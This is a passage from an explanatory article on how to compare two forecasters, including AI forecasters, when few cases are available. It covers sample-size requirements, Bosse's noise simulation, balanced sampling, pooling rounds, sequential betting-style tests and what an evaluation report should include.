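| Net benefit at a 30% cut-off | 407 | 175 |
| Ratio of observed to predicted events | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope (whether the probabilities are too extreme or too cautious) | 949 | 408 |

One hundred events is six times what the first measure requires and a quarter of what the last one requires. The required number also depends on how precise an answer the researchers want. Narrowing the target interval for the calibration slope from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the requirement from 949 patients to 2,137.

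The old rule is still in use, probably because it requires no assumptions. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain*, a 2026 study of liver cancer patients, had a planned sample of 400 because a quarter of them, or 100, were expected to have the event.

The rule would work fairly well for comparing A and B, although it was not designed for comparing two yes-or-no forecasters. At a 15% base rate, 100 successes would require about 667 projects. With that many projects, each forecaster's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and the accuracy comparison would have about 78% power to detect a true difference of five points.

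### Bosse's simulation

Forecasters who give probabilities provide more information per case, but comparing them can still take hundreds of questions. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Nikos Bosse, a researcher at the forecasting site Metaculus, simulated a comparison between a forecaster who always states the true probability and one who states it with some random error.

1. Draw 1,000 true probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and draw a yes or no for each event with that probability.
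2. Convert each probability *p* to log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), add normally distributed noise and convert back. The standard deviation of the noise is 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1.
3. Give each forecast a log score, and use a paired t-test to compare the noisy forecaster with the perfect one on different numbers of questions.
4. Repeat all of this 1,000 times and count how often the difference is significant.

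Adding the noise in log odds makes it more realistic, since it takes much stronger evidence to move a forecast from 94.5% to 99.5% than from 50% to 55%. At a noise level of 0.5, forecasts are off by 6.5 percentage points on average.

Bosse found that even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, fewer than half of the simulation runs were significant. The table gives the approximate share of significant runs at each noise level. These shares were calculated from the simulation's design using a normal approximation, not counted from the runs.

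| Noise level | Average error | 50 questions | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 point | 3% | 4% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 4 points | 6% | 9% | 14% | 27% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 6.5 points | 10% | 17% | 29% | 60% | 88% |
| 1 | 12 points | 26% | 46% | 74% | 98% | Over 99% |

Reaching 80% power would take about 230 questions at the highest noise level and about 800 at the next highest. The better forecaster often scores better, but not by a significant margin. In Bosse's runs with 50 questions, the perfect forecaster scored worse than the noisiest one about 8% of the time and worse than one with half as much noise about 24% of the time.

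One reader asked in the comments whether a difference that doesn't show up after 100 questions matters at all. The reply was that a consistent error of about 10 points does matter, and that even an error that large is hard to detect. This is convincing for an investor who will use the forecasts hundreds of times, but less so for someone making a single decision.

Readers also wondered whether a better test than the t-test exists, since both forecasters answer the same questions and every outcome is yes or no, but nobody in the thread named one. One commenter pointed out that if the worse forecaster scores better in 20% of tournaments, there is a hard limit to how well any test could identify the better one.

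A commenter also objected that the simulated differences are too small. The top 20 forecasters in a recent Metaculus tournament differed by about 0.05 on average, which the commenter compared to the highest noise level. If that figure is a difference in log score, it falls between the results for the two highest noise levels, which score about 0.02 and 0.08 worse than the perfect forecaster. But some of the gap between tournament scores is luck, so the true differences are probably smaller.

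The simulation is optimistic in two ways. Its questions are independent, and its true probabilities are spread evenly, so about half of the events happen. When success is rare, each question provides less information, and detecting the same noise would take about one and a half times as many questions for projects like the 40 that forecaster D saw.

### When more cases cannot be had

Asking for probabilities takes little effort and can reveal skill that accuracy misses. With about 320 cases, a test would have 80% power to detect D's lead of 0.02 in Brier score over a constant 15% forecast. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate a similar number for AI forecasters competing against prediction-market prices. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 questions by their calculation, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

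A few dozen questions are sometimes enough. In *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, Bosse compared the two sites' forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus had the better Brier score, 0.084 against Manifold's 0.107, and the difference was significant in a paired test. Metaculus was also ahead on 48 of the 64 questions. If each site had an even chance of being ahead on every question, a split that wide would occur about once in 13,000 comparisons, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the result may not extend to other questions. The 64 were not randomly selected, Metaculus usually had many more forecasters on each, and Bosse works at Metaculus.

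**Ranking or pairing the cases** avoids the loss of information that Cohen calculated for yes-or-no outcomes. Ranking is suitable only if the evaluator cares about the whole order, including which failures did slightly better than others. Pairing a success with a failure and asking which one succeeded makes every question informative, but six successes still provide only six separate pairs. This is also easier than an investor's task, because the forecaster knows that one of the two succeeded.

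**Adding successes by design** means choosing, say, 100 past successes and 100 past failures instead of 200 random projects. The evaluator then weights the results to match the real base rate. The table compares the standard errors of the two designs, using A's rates and a base rate of 15%.

| Score | 200 random projects | 100 successes and 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 9.1 points | 5.0 points |
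| False alarm rate | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Accuracy, after reweighting | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |

The gain is almost all in sensitivity, and the false alarm rate becomes less certain. That uncertainty matters when the real base rate is very low. At a base rate of 1.9%, a forecaster with 50 hits and 6 false alarms in the balanced set would have a precision of 14% after reweighting, and one fewer false alarm would raise it to 16%. The design also requires outcomes that are already known, so the evaluator has to make sure the forecasters don't know them. The successes and failures have to be random samples of all successes and all failures. Leaving out ambiguous companies, as some startup datasets do, breaks this condition, and reweighting can't correct for it.

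**Pooling rounds** is slower but needs fewer special methods. Eight rounds of 40 projects would provide the 312 projects needed to compare A and B. The evaluator should count the disagreements within each round and then add them up, since the rounds may differ in difficulty. Metaculus deliberately asked more uncertain questions in one quarter than in the previous one, which lowered one kind of score for AI forecasters even though Metaculus believed their skill had risen. Scores that compare forecasters on the same questions are much less affected by such changes. Pooling also assumes that the forecasters stay the same, which is doubtful for language models that developers replace every few months.

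On some topics, evaluators can produce more questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions about future events and later determines the answers. It produced 1,499 questions, of which 29% resolved as yes. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, releases 500 questions every two weeks. But it can include the same question for several dates, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the answers can then be dependent even if an analysis treats them as separate. A forecaster's record on such questions is also weak evidence of its ability to pick startups, unless skill carries over from one to the other.

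### Testing as outcomes arrive

An evaluator who pools rounds will want to look at the results after each one and stop when the answer is clear. With ordinary tests, this inflates the false positive rate. If two forecasters are equally good, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches has a 14% chance of showing a significant difference at some point.

One solution is to treat the evidence as winnings from a bet. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a third of the current stake on A at every disagreement, so the stake grows by a third when A wins and shrinks by a third when B wins. If A is no better than B, the stake isn't expected to grow, and Ville's inequality implies that it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every outcome and declare A better if it reaches 20.

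A's six wins and three losses would bring the stake to (4/3)⁶ × (2/3)³ = 1.66. To allow for either forecaster being better, the evaluator needs a second stake that bets on B, and each stake has to reach 40 instead of 20. If A wins two-thirds of disagreements in the long run, the stake on A will reach 40 after about 300 projects on average, close to the fixed test's 312, but the actual number could be much smaller or larger. The evaluator also has to choose the size of each bet before seeing the outcome. Betting a third of the stake is fastest on average for a forecaster that wins two-thirds of disagreements.

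Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed a more general method for forecasters who give probabilities. It tests which forecaster has been better on average so far, without assuming that the gap stays constant. Some earlier methods test the hypothesis that one forecaster is never better than the other, which can mislead. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster that is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test would eventually reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, although it is clearly worse overall.

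Their method also gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average difference in at least 95% of repetitions. In their simulations, ordinary 95% intervals fell far short of this standard when checked continuously.

The method was applied to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 to compare betting odds with forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight. The odds had the better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and the advantage became clear after about 10,000 games. A stake of 1 bet against the hypothesis that the odds were no better reached 2,979.

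The freedom to stop at any time has a price:

- The intervals are wider than ordinary ones for a fixed number of cases.
- The scores need to have limits. The Brier score and accuracy do, but the log score can be infinite, so it needs an adjusted version.
- Forecasts made several rounds before their outcomes are harder to handle, and Choe and Ramdas call better methods for them a challenging problem.

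The last point matters for startups because a company can raise a Series A at any time before the deadline but counts as a failure only once the deadline passes. The first outcomes would therefore all be successes, which would favor B because it flags more projects. The evaluator can avoid this by adding a round to the tally only after every project in it has an outcome.

### What to report about a few cases

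A small test is more useful if other people can check it and combine it with later ones. For that, a report needs the following.

- **The full table.** The hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives of each forecaster let readers calculate any score and apply their own price for a miss. For a comparison, the report should also show how the forecasters' calls overlap among successes and among failures.
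- **Results for each case.** A row per project should give each forecast, its date, the outcome as an amount and any group, such as the sector or year. Readers can then run a paired test, try other success thresholds or allow for related cases.
- **The baselines.** Always-no and random flagging belong next to the forecasters' scores, calculated on the same cases.
- **Intervals and denominators.** Each score needs an interval and the number of cases behind it, and the difference between forecasters needs its own paired interval.
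- **Choices made in advance.** These include the success threshold, the decision cut-off, the main comparison, the test and the rule for stopping. The report should also say how many forecasters or versions the evaluator tried.

Only cases that both forecasters judged should count. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 questions, but the experts had answered only 157 in the main set and 41 in a second one. Sometimes the forecasters have no questions in common. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment objects to claims that AI has overtaken its Superforecasters because, in the test behind those claims, newer models had answered entirely different questions. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells human forecasts.

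Riley and colleagues point out that authors following TRIPOD, a medical reporting guideline, should explain how they arrived at their sample size. For a few dozen cases, the honest explanation is often that no more were available. The evaluator can then state the smallest difference the test had a good chance of detecting, which is about 20 percentage points for the 40 projects.

Readers also need evidence that the forecasts came before the outcomes. Csaszar and colleagues posted theirs online in advance. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's system, forecasters submit a hash, a short code computed from their forecasts and a secret number. After the deadline they reveal the forecasts and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the forecasts haven't changed. Hiding the forecasts until the deadline keeps rivals from copying them. An evaluator could use a hash to protect a success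 threshold too.
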